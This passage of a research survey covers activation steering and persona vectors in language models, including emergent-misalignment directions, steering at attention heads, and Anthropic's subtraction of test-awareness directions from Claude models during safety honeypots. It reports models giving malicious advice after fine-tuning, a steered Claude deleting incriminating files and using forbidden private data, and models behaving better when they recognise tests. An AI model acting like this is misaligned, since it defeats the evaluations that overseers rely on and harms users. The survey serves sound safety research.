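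The researchers then replayed some troubling conversations with capping on. In one, a user who believed they were uncovering a theory of AI consciousness mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen originally replied, "You're touching the edges of something real", but the capped model hedged and didn't encourage the delusion. In another, Llama endorsed a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version identified signs of serious distress. These are selected examples. The user's messages were also the same in both versions, so the replays don't show how a real conversation would have continued.

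The axis is also partly specific to English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* compares axes from 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Their cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, while two extractions in English had a similarity of 0.969. In all 30 other languages, the average default reply fell below the English floor. Capping at that floor would therefore steer ordinary conversations in those languages, much as constant addition does.

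The direction transfers across languages better than the floor does. In nine languages, steering towards the Assistant end of the axis cut the rate of clearly harmful help on jailbreak prompts from 51.1% to 22.9%. Each language's own axis did only slightly better than the English one.

### Using role vectors against sycophancy

Some of the role vectors published by the Assistant axis team also reduce sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 300 philosophical questions in which the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers. It compared the vectors for a sceptic, a devil's advocate and a judge with one built from sycophantic and honest answers. The role vectors were nearly perpendicular to that vector, with cosine similarities below 0.17, but on average they achieved 68% of its effect in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3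 32B. Nearly perpendicular directions can have similar effects on refusal too.

The result for Qwen is weaker than it looks, because random vectors of the same size also reduced its sycophancy, by widely varying amounts. The three role vectors beat the random average by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 in Gemma. The roles' names are a poor guide to what their vectors do. Steering towards a peacekeeper didn't reliably make Gemma more sycophantic. Kelkar and colleagues reduced sycophancy in both models with the scientist vector, but they had to steer Gemma towards it and Qwen away from it.

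### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change a model's character by accident. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including arguments for enslaving humans. They called this emergent misalignment, and later work produced it by training models on bad medical, legal and financial advice.

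Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, found a direction behind emergent misalignment by subtracting the mean activation on aligned answers from the mean on misaligned ones. Adding the direction to an ordinary model made it misaligned. Ablating it made other misaligned models more aligned, including ones fine-tuned on different data. Directions from separately fine-tuned models mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, which suggests that different kinds of bad data cause similar internal changes.

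In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for the change without first defining a misalignment direction. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers in eight fields, and on secure or insecure code. All the datasets with wrong answers or insecure code, and none of the others, caused broad misalignment. For example, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

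They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare activations before and after fine-tuning. They steered with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best without making more than 10% of answers incoherent. The strongest feature responds to quotes from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that give the model a persona, so they call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

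Many of the other nine features relate to sarcasm or satire, and the features differ in their effects. The toxic persona feature leads to more suggestions of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features produces factual errors. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn many characters, including bad ones, from their original training text. A model could then easily imitate bad advice by strengthening a bad character, but this would also strengthen the character's other habits.

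The toxic persona feature can also serve as an early warning. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Misalignment became visible at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Training the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

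OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, covers the features that became less active. The feature whose activity fell most is normally most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring it brought misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models, but subtracting features of this kind from the original model caused comparatively little misalignment. Training on bad advice therefore seems to strengthen a harmful character and weaken the default one. This weakening resembles drift along the Assistant axis, but the two directions come from different models, so they can't be compared by cosine similarity.

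### How general the misalignment directions are

Later work confirmed that persona features exist in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They chose about 30 candidate features per model by reading descriptions of what activates each feature, and 20% of these candidates caused misalignment when added.

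In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a feature for harmful jailbreak personas made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. The best features in Llama and Qwen reached only 25% and 16%. Random features whose activity had also changed almost never caused misalignment, so the effect doesn't come only from disturbing the model. Steering could also repair misaligned models. For example, strengthening a feature for the assistant's role in Llama cut misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%.

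Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web pages for text that activates the harmful features, and found many stories of villains and domination. Training on these human-written pages did not produce coherent misalignment. But after training on question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote, inspired by the same pages, up to 10.8% of answers were misaligned. So the content matters, but so does either the question-and-answer format or something about model-written text.

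Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that there is one general misalignment direction. They extracted directions from models fine-tuned on different data and compared them:

| Base model | Data for the two fine-tuned models | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
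| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

The directions are similar when both datasets consist of advice or chat, but much less so when one of them is code. Data written as code also produced about half as much misalignment as data with the same content written as advice.

Ablating the wrong direction can increase misalignment. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. Li and colleagues don't compare this with ablating a random direction, so the increase could be due to something specific to code or to a general sensitivity to edits at that layer.

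They also argue against describing emergent misalignment as a switch to an evil persona. After fine-tuning, models behaved worst on prompts whose activations were close to those for the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. When models were just told to be evil, the average correlation was close to zero, but models differed widely. The correlation was −0.66 for Olmo, about the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 for Gemma.

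These findings are compatible with the OpenAI results if fine-tuned models use some of the same persona features in different proportions. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature active in all their misaligned models, but the insecure-code model had the most unusual mix of features. A direction calculated from overall activations would reflect the whole mix, so it could differ between two models that share an important feature.

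### Steering several values at once

A deployed model usually needs several good traits at once, and some are simple to combine. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes work that creates mixed personalities by adding and subtracting vectors for the Big Five personality traits, but other behaviours are harder to separate.

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, removed two-dimensional subspaces for different behaviours from six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Removing one often affected other behaviours about as much as the target. The effects were also lopsided. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the subspace for refusing deceptive requests affected many other categories, while removing the one for refusing harmful requests had mostly local effects. Behaviours whose subspaces overlapped were more likely to interact,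 but the largest effects came from subspaces close to the directions that track the model's final decision. Many of these comparisons are between types of refusal, which are probably more alike than, say, honesty and warmth.

The clearest example of nearly identical directions comes from Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*. They wanted models to follow an organization's values, such as innovation, confidentiality and respect. Each workplace scenario in their dataset is tagged with whichever of 21 values apply. For each scenario, they generated one answer that follows all the tagged values and one that violates them, then calculated a difference in means for each value.

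The 21 directions were almost the same, with average cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.94 in three models, because of how the researchers built the pairs. A scenario tagged with both innovation and confidentiality contributes the same pair of answers to both values, and that pair mostly captures the difference between complying and not complying.

Reweighting can't fix this. Suppose two values have the directions (1, 0) and (0.94, 0.34), whose cosine similarity is 0.94. Equal weights give (0.97, 0.17), and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give about (0.99, 0.03). These are only 8 degrees apart, even though the second almost ignores one value. In the experiments without a values prompt, weighting the directions by their reliability changed compliance by at most one percentage point.

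Mittal and colleagues therefore built pairs of answers that isolate one value. The prompt for one answer listed all the relevant values, and the prompt for the other left out the target value. They kept a pair only if leaving out the target value made the answer stop complying with it, and both answers still followed at least half of the other values. This reduced the average size of the cosine similarities to about 0.1 in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and to 0.45 in Phi-3.5-mini.

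The table shows how often the models followed *every* value tagged in a scenario.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60.8% | 63.9% | 61.6% |
| Prompt listing the values | 67.4% | 72.1% | 60.5% |
| Prompt and ordinary directions | 67.0% | 72.5% | 57.8% |
| Prompt and ordinary directions, reweighted | 66.0% | 72.9% | 58.1% |
| Prompt and isolating directions | 69.6% | 75.2% | 72.6% |
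| Prompt and isolating directions, reweighted | 69.1% | 75.5% | 69.2% |

Combining the prompt with steering along ordinary directions barely improved on the prompt alone, and it made Phi worse. Steering with isolating directions did better, although its unweighted gains over the prompt alone were not statistically significant for Qwen or Mistral.

The improvement also didn't come from controlling the values independently. When the researchers steered for one value at a time, compliance with that value fell on average in Qwen and Mistral. It rose in Phi, but by less than half as much as compliance with the other values changed. The unweighted method that did best on Qwen and Phi averages all the isolating pairs into one vector and uses it in every scenario. In tests without the prompt, restricting the reweighted version to the values that applied in each scenario lowered compliance in two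 of the three models.

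## Persona control at three attention heads compared with the whole residual stream

Most of the steering described so far adds a direction to the residual stream, where every later component can respond to it. In *Steering at the Source*, a team at the University of Tokyo tested whether it matters where a persona vector enters the model. At the same text quality, steering three attention heads usually produced a stronger trait than steering the whole residual stream. Of the cases covered here, this is the strongest evidence that components still matter, but it doesn't establish that the model stores a persona in those heads.

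### Coherence, and a benchmark that missed the damage

The Tokyo team tested six personas on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas are harmful. The other three are humorous, passionate and "loser", a defeatist. GPT-4.1-mini scored every reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence.

Adding a persona vector strengthens the trait up to a point, after which the text becomes incoherent. One reply at a strength of 2.5 consisted largely of the word "like". It scored 0.3 for coherence but 55.9 for the trait, so a trait score means little by itself. Coherence fell sooner and more steeply when the researchers amplified a trait than when they suppressed one.

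Standard benchmarks didn't detect most of this damage. MMLU scores changed by at most 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths that made the text incoherent. This is probably because the team steered only the reply tokens, and an MMLU reply is a single letter, which leaves almost no room for errors to build up. A stable MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that steering left a model intact. Scores on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, declined only at higher strengths than coherence did. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under the unsteered model, didn't track coherence reliably.

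### From one layer to three heads

The team hypothesizes that the residual stream is a bad place to steer because it contains the summed outputs of all earlier components. A difference in means taken from the stream may include unrelated information about facts, places or times, and a large steering strength amplifies all of it. A vector taken from the components that first write the persona should contain less of this noise.

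To find those components, the researchers calculated a persona vector at the input and output of every attention and MLP layer, then compared the vectors across layers using cosine similarity. In the residual stream, the direction changed gradually through the early layers, shifted sharply after attention layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, and then stayed nearly constant to the end. Average activations on 1,000 ordinary questions showed no such shift in Llama and a weaker pattern in Qwen, so the shift isn't just a general feature of how these models process text.

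Steering confirmed that these layers are important. Adding the vectors to attention outputs had a large effect on the trait at the layers where the direction shifts, while adding them to MLP outputs had little effect. The exception was hallucination in Qwen, where steering worked best at layer 19.

The researchers then scored the heads within each of these layers. Let cᵢ be the part of the attention layer's persona vector that head i writes, and c the sum over all heads. The head contribution score is:

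sᵢ = cᵢ·c

For example, if three heads write (3, 0), (1, 2) and (0, −1), the total is (4, 1) and the scores are 12, 6 and −1. A high score means a head writes a lot of the persona vector, and a negative score means its output partly cancels the combined output of the other heads.

In layer 20 of Qwen, heads 3, 5 and 28 had high scores for every persona, as did heads 24, 30 and 32 in layer 14 of Llama. (The numbering must contain an error, because the published lists for Llama include both a head 0 and a head 32, but each layer has only 32 heads.) Ranking the heads by cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the vectors, gave the same heads. The researchers call them style modulation heads. For hallucination in Qwen, they steered heads 8, 9 and 11 of layer 19 instead, so even in this model they didn't use the same heads for all six personas.

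The researchers also told Qwen to adopt each persona and then zeroed the outputs of high-scoring heads in layers 20, 15 and 19, one after another. Trait scores dropped sharply, while coherence and MMLU stayed stable. Zeroing random heads had no such effect. This is evidence that the high-scoring heads normally help express a persona, which steering alone can't show. But the drop came from zeroing heads in three layers, so the three heads in layer 20 are not the whole mechanism.

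### Comparing the places

To compare steering locations, the team varied the steering strength at each one and plotted the trait score against coherence. They summarized each curve by averaging the best trait score available at each coherence level from 80 to 100. For example, if the best score is 60 for coherence levels from 80 to 90 and 20 for levels from 90 to 100, the average is 40.

By this measure, the three heads were the best place to steer in 11 of 12 comparisons on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. When used to make Qwen humorous, they scored 60.7, compared with 29.6 for the residual stream after the attention layer and 17.8 for the stream after the MLP layer. The table below shows a more cautious version of the score, averaged over the six personas. For suppression, a higher score means less of the trait remained.

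| Place steered | Qwen, amplifying | Llama, amplifying | Qwen, suppressing | Llama, suppressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the MLP layer | 23.7 | 24.8 | 72.0 | 48.8 |
| Residual stream after the attention layer | 29.4 | 31.1 | 79.4 | 63.0 |
| Whole attention output | 30.7 | 25.4 | 75.8 | 70.8 |
| Three heads | 39.5 | 36.4 | 87.6 | 91.8 |

The averages hide large differences between personas. Amplifying evil barely worked anywhere, with no score above 7 on this version of the measure. The exceptions on Llama were the three harmful traits, which were easiest to amplify in the residual stream after the attention layer, according to the original version of the score. When the team amplified harmful traits, steering the stream also sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores less than steering the heads did.

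The results may also understate how well residual-stream steering can work. The team appears to have steered all locations, including the residual stream, at the layer where attention steering worked best. In Llama that was layer 14, whereas Chen and colleagues had recommended layer 16 for the residual stream.

The pattern was less clear in two larger models. In Gemma-3-12B, the persona direction shifted several times, and steering worked at six different attention layers. Its output stayed coherent even at the highest trait scores, so the problem that head steering is meant to solve was much milder. In Qwen3-30B, the most effective layer depended on the trait, and the contribution scores didn't fully predict which heads worked. The researchers suggest that larger models may spread the function over more layers.

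### Steering a head also changes the residual stream

In Qwen and Llama, a head's output passes only through an output matrix before the layer adds it to the residual stream. Adding a fixed vector to the head's output therefore adds a fixed vector to the stream, so describing head steering as an alternative to steering the stream is slightly misleading. In the example with three heads, steering the first head adds a multiple of (3, 0) to the stream, and steering the whole attention output adds a multiple of (4, 1). Both edits enter the stream at the same point and differ only in direction.

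The comparison is evidence that a persona vector taken from the whole residual stream contains extra content that harms steering, not that the stream is a bad place to intervene. Leaving out most of the heads helps filter out that content and gives a better direction. Restricting the vector to one attention layer wasn't enough, since the layer's whole attention output did about as well as the residual stream in Qwen and worse in Llama when amplifying traits.

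### Choosing heads, then directions within them

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) had already varied the choice of heads and the choice of direction separately. They wanted LLaMA-7B to give more truthful answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed around common misconceptions. For each of the model's 1,024 heads, they trained a linear probe to tell from the head's output whether an answer was true. Many probes did no better than guessing, but the best was right 83.3% of the time. They then steered the heads with the most accurate probes, trying several directions in each.

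The score in the table is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model cannot score well by always replying "I have no comment".

| Heads steered | Direction within each head | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5% |
| Selected by probe | Random | 31.2% |
| Selected by probe | The probe's own direction | 34.8% |
| Selected by probe | Difference in means | 42.3% |
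| All | Difference in means | 35.4% |

Steering the right heads in a random direction achieved almost nothing, and the best kind of direction lost more than half its benefit when applied to every head. The probe's own direction, which best separates true from false answers, was poor for steering. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the full method doubled the score from 32.5% to 65.1%.

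### A successful edit doesn't locate a behaviour

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found strong evidence against the idea that the selected heads store truthfulness. They repeated the experiment on Alpaca with 16 heads. With difference-in-means vectors, the heads chosen by probes did far better than random ones. Wang and Veitch then optimized the edit for each set of heads, rewarding the model for preferring true answers to false ones. With these optimized edits, 16 random heads often worked as well as the selected ones, and both did about as well as editing all the heads.

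Wang and Veitch also edited 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time. For five of them, editing that head alone was as effective as editing every head, and none of the five had a very accurate probe. If several unrelated heads can each control truthfulness, success at one of them is weak evidence of where the model represents truthfulness.

This result is less surprising because even a single-head edit can use information from the other 31 heads. The trained edit writes only through the chosen heads, but its strength at each token depends on the outputs of *all* the heads in the layer.

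The Tokyo results may have a similar explanation. The difference in means might be cleaner at the three heads than elsewhere, in which case trained vectors at other heads could work just as well. The team's experiment zeroing the three heads is better evidence of what those heads do, because it removed something the model was using.

Researchers who edit facts in language models had met the same problem earlier. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, outputs correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence (such as "Paris") and then restores the original activations at a few layers to see whether this recovers the right answer. They also overwrote each fact with ROME, which makes a rank-one change to one MLP output matrix.

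Tracing effects barely predicted editing success, though they should predict it if a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, where people normally apply ROME, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

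ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and with tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where the layer explained much less of the variation. Across all of these, tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model adds at others. The places where causal tracing finds the model carrying a fact on its way to an answer can differ from the places where an edit will have the desired effect.

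### Turning a steering vector into weight edits

A steering vector can also help to choose components. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use it to calculate a permanent change to individual heads and MLP neurons. They start with a difference in means v, scaled to length 1, for the output of each attention or MLP layer. If W is the matrix through which a head or neuron writes to the residual stream, they add a rank-one matrix to it:

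ΔW = λvkᵀ

The read direction k is Wᵀv, also scaled to length 1. With this choice, the size of the edit's effect on each input is proportional to the component's original output along v. The edit therefore multiplies that output by a constant and leaves the rest of the component's output unchanged.

The size of the edit depends on g, the cosine similarity between v and the component's average output:

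λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

The researcher tunes the constants ρ and α. With ρ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, a component with a g of 0.3 gets a λ of 2, one with a g of −0.15 gets a λ of −0.5, and any component with a g between −0.1 and 0.1 stays unchanged. The method thus strengthens components that support the behaviour and weakens those that oppose it.

Sun and colleagues compared this with steering selected heads or units on Llama 2 7B to make the model refuse harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks. The last column averages the model's scores on maths, programming and common-sense questions.

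| Method | Jailbreaks refused | Score on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 35.5% |
| Inference-time intervention | 70.5% | 27.2% |
| Scaling selected units (AUSteer) | 77.2% | 30.2% |
| AUSteer, setting with most refusals | 87.5% | 16.0% |
| Steer2Edit | 88.2% | 28.0% |

The edit gives a better trade-off than ordinary steering, but it still lowers the score on ordinary questions. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, it raised refusals from 66.6% to 97.0% while that score fell from 51.8% to 35.7%. Ordinary steering reached only 78.9% refusals but kept the score at 48.1%. Each method chose its own components, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of editing weights from the benefit of picking better components.

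The best settings changed a small number of attention heads for refusal and truthfulness, but many MLP neurons across many layers for shortening a model's reasoning. Methods that steer a single layer hardly shortened the reasoning at all, and a researcher who looked only for a few important heads would have missed these neurons. As with inference-time intervention, though, these patterns show where a particular vector is useful for editing, and other components might work as well.

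### Steering with a few dozen numbers

A single number in a head's output is an even smaller unit than the head. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, call these numbers neurons, although they come from attention heads, not MLP layers. Their method adds a separate amount to each of a few neurons, which can be in any head of any layer.

The method chooses neurons by comparing their activations on prompts with and without worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into French. It multiplies each neuron's difference by an estimate of how strongly the neuron affects the correct answer, and keeps the neurons with the largest products. It then adjusts which neurons are included and how much each one is changed, over up to 50 steps. This matters because the neurons' effects don't simply add up. Some neurons that looked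 helpful by themselves lowered the score of the right answer, and the best amount for one neuron depended on the others.

Changing 64 neurons (fewer than 0.1% of those available) gave average accuracies of 86% to 98% on 12 tasks in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, without any examples in the prompt. Changing 64 neurons without the repeated adjustments gave 53% to 74%. Function vectors, an earlier method that adds one vector to the residual stream, reached 33% to 63% on the two models where it could be used, even at the best layer for each task.

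With fewer than 64 neurons, spreading them across layers worked much better than confining them to one layer, but with 64 or more, a single layer was usually enough.

The numbers in a head's output are no more special than the coordinates of the residual stream, so selecting a neuron doesn't show that it has a meaning. The method also trains the amounts, which is what made random heads effective for Wang and Veitch. Training amounts for 64 random neurons would be a useful control.

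Ernst and colleagues also steered Gemma 2 towards concepts such as personal struggles or informal speech, using 256 neurons for each. Concepts with related meanings tended to share neurons, which is some evidence of structure in the selection. But 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the 150 sets they examined, so much of each set seems to serve general text generation rather than the particular concept.

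### When steering diverts attention

The Tokyo team attributes lost coherence to unrelated information in the steering vector. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, found another cause, which is that steering can make heads attend to the wrong tokens. They studied query steering, which adds a vector r to the query that a head compares with each token's key. If k is the token's key, λ the steering strength and d the number of dimensions in the head, the token's attention score changes by:

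λ(r·k)/√d

Adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the attention weights unchanged, so query steering has an effect only if it changes some tokens' scores more than others. Suppose one important token has a score of 4 and 20 unimportant tokens each have a score of 0. The important token gets about 73% of the attention. If steering raises the other scores to 2, the important token's share falls to 27%.

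In real models, a few tokens usually matter this much. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 typically received 80% of a head's attention, and stronger steering moved more of that attention elsewhere. In one example, a model steered towards power-seeking failed to solve a maths problem, writing that the prompt didn't give the price of a pizza when it did.

Query steering works only by changing attention, so preventing all changes in attention would also prevent steering. When Luo and colleagues removed the parts of r that distinguish between tokens, most of the steering effect disappeared. They propose a more selective remedy, key-orthogonal projection. For each head, they collect the differences between the keys of important and unimportant tokens on ordinary tasks, and find the few directions that account for 90% of the squared size of these differences. They remove those directions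 from r, but only in the 20% of heads where steering would divert the most attention. Steering can still shift attention from one important token to another.

The table gives some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B. A language model rated power-seeking from 1 to 4.

| Method | Power-seeking | TruthfulQA | Grade-school maths | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 | 46.1% | 75.2% | 66.3% |
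| Residual-stream steering | 2.49 | 76.8% | 14.0% | 25.0% |
| Query steering | 2.55 | 66.1% | 22.5% | 34.2% |
| Query steering with the projection | 2.51 | 65.9% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

The projection kept nearly all of the steering effect and prevented most of the damage to the model's other abilities. The comparison puts the other methods at a disadvantage, because Luo and colleagues chose the strengths that steered best, regardless of the harm to other abilities. But the projection also preserved ability better across the whole range of strengths they tried on query steering. When query steering made the model put its reply in quotation marks, the model found a fact in a 16,000-token text 88.2% of the time with the projection and 72.6% without it.

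Steering the residual stream changes queries, keys, values and MLP inputs all at once, so it is unknown whether diverted attention also explains the damage this does to the text. In a refusal experiment, Cheng and colleagues held the attention weights fixed and found that steering still mostly worked. Holding them fixed while adding a persona vector could test the explanation, since much of the coherence should return if diverted attention causes the damage.

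The projection also shows why someone who has found a good direction still has to test where to apply it. The harmful part of a query vector depends on the keys in the head that receives it, so the same direction can be safe in one head and damaging in another. A site that works well for steering isn't necessarily where the model normally produces the behaviour.

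## Evaluation awareness: steering frontier models during safety tests

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it misbehaves when it has the chance, for example by blackmailing someone or deleting evidence. These tests reveal little if the model recognizes them and behaves better than it would in real use. Anthropic chose not to publish full results from one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often wrote that it was being tested. In a passage Simon Willison quotes, the company says it doesn't trust those results to represent behaviour in real situations.

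Anthropic's researchers have used steering to counter evaluation awareness. They look for directions that represent being tested, subtract them from the activations while the model takes the test, and check whether it behaves worse. Telling the model that the situation is real doesn't solve the problem, because the test scenarios are already presented as real.

### Subtracting test awareness from Claude Sonnet 4.5

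Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with the model in 2025, describes the method in the most detail. The main test used 100 honeypot prompts, invented scenarios that give the model a motive to misbehave and a chance to get away with it. Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions, but more than 80% of the time it mentioned that it might be in a test.

The researchers tried 14 directions. Ten were sparse autoencoder features. Four of these had become more active on misalignment tests during training, including one for "fake or suspicious content". The researchers found the other six by less systematic methods, such as checking which features were active when the model mentioned being tested. Each of the remaining four directions was the difference in activations between two short prompts. In one pair, one prompt described the model as an AI "undergoing testing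 via a simulated conversation with a user" and the other described it as an AI "having a conversation with a user".

The researchers subtracted one direction at a time at every token position, choosing strengths by trial and error and discarding garbled replies. Subtracting any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. The rate of misaligned actions rose to 8–9% with the most effective directions, while most of the others gave 1–5% or none. Subtracting ten random features as a control reduced mentions of testing by less and caused no misaligned actions.

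The control is good evidence that disturbing the model isn't enough to make it misbehave on these prompts. The evidence is weaker for the four prompt-pair directions, because the random features matched the other autoencoder features in length but not the prompt-pair vectors. Those vectors varied in length, so some may have disturbed the model more than the random features did.

One honeypot shows why the result is hard to interpret. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete files that would incriminate it, and it didn't mention a test. With the "testing" direction subtracted, it completed its routine tasks and then deleted the files. This suggests that awareness can affect behaviour even when the model doesn't write about it. But the steered model didn't reason about the deletion, whereas the unsteered model usually does reason about its misbehaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may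 have impaired the model's reasoning.

The effect also depended on the test. On 50 prompts that gave the model an opportunity to sabotage research, the rate of misaligned actions rose from zero to a few percent, or one to a few prompts. On a test about framing someone for financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering, and in some cases it misbehaved on the honeypots more often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, whose rate was about 11%. The final version stayed below that rate, so its improvement during training probably wasn't all due to recognizing tests.

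In automated audits, where another model plays the user and makes up the results of tool calls, steering with several of the directions increased misbehaviour more than steering with random features did. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions or situations instead of pursuing harmful goals of its own. In one audit, it used private data marked "DO NOT USE" while acknowledging that this violated the policy.

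To check whether the model's ordinary behaviour depends on these directions, the researchers collected 1,000 unsteered replies from the earlier version and measured the four features that had grown during training. Among replies that didn't mention testing, the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. Most of the variation in behaviour between replies comes from something other than these features.

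### A model with a known reaction to being tested

Nobody knows how Sonnet 4.5 would have behaved if it had believed the honeypots were real, so the steered results can't be checked against a correct answer. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model whose deployment behavior is known. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), they trained it to write Python type hints (optional labels for the kinds of data in a program) during evaluation but not in deployment. The model also treats any interaction with a certain fictional company as an evaluation.

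Steering towards deployment reduced the evaluation behaviour. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that the team could also produce evaluation behaviour on deployment prompts by steering in the opposite direction. This second result makes it less likely that the first came from damage to the model, because damage could easily stop an optional behaviour but is unlikely to start one that happens to match the model's training.

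This is the best evidence that steering can reveal how a model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested, but the model was an easy case because it showed its awareness only in code and relied partly on a trained trigger. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* proposes a harder case, a model that infers from ordinary cues in the prompt that it is being tested and has been trained not to mention this in its reasoning.

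Results for models without such training are mixed. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), cited in the same paper, found that the size and even the direction of the change in safety-related behaviour from steering test awareness depended on the model. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applied Hua and colleagues' approach to Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B. Suppressing awareness hardly changed the model's self-preservation score, but increasing awareness lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%, while the rate of words suggesting awareness rose from 0.8% to 5.2%. Awareness could therefore make this model look safer, but the model apparently showed too little of it in the original test for suppression to matter.

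### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models, with different directions and controls. The table shows the results of the automated audits.

| Model | Directions subtracted | Change in misaligned behaviour | Effect of control directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Four from contrasting prompts, plus autoencoder features | Modest increase | Random features had similar but weaker effects |
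| Claude Opus 4.6 | Four from contrasting prompts | Moderate increase, mainly from one direction | Much smaller |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Three from contrasting prompts | Moderate increase from all three | Smaller or not significant |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (earlier version) | Three from contrasting prompts | Moderate increase from all three | Same direction but weaker |

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic stopped training on scenarios that resemble honeypots. The model still mentioned testing about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did, but steering affected its behaviour less. In his comments on the card, Hua tentatively suggests that the new training made the model rely less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave well.

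The researchers steered Opus 4.5 only at its middle layer, subtracting a vector a quarter as long as the average activation there. From Opus 4.6 onwards, they steered every layer, using a strength of a tenth. Vectors added at successive layers accumulate in the residual stream, so the lower strength doesn't necessarily make the overall edit weaker.

Anthropic also changed the controls for Opus 4.6, replacing random features with differences between sentences unrelated to testing, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving. These controls match the awareness directions more closely because the researchers made both in the same way. Only the direction that contrasts testing with conversation had a clear effect. It raised misaligned behaviour above the level of unsteered Opus 4.5, but not above the level of unsteered Sonnet 4.5.

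Steering had little effect on most other tests. Opus 4.6 almost never misbehaved in the blackmail, research sabotage and financial crime scenarios, with or without steering. In Opus 4.5, some awareness directions slightly increased blackmail, while random features didn't. But on tests of sycophancy and helping to deceive users, some awareness directions made Opus 4.5 behave better, and random features sometimes had effects just as large. The researchers also checked whether the two models were deliberately underperforming on practical biology questions, since that could hide dangerous abilities. Subtracting awareness or refusal directions didn't change their scores.

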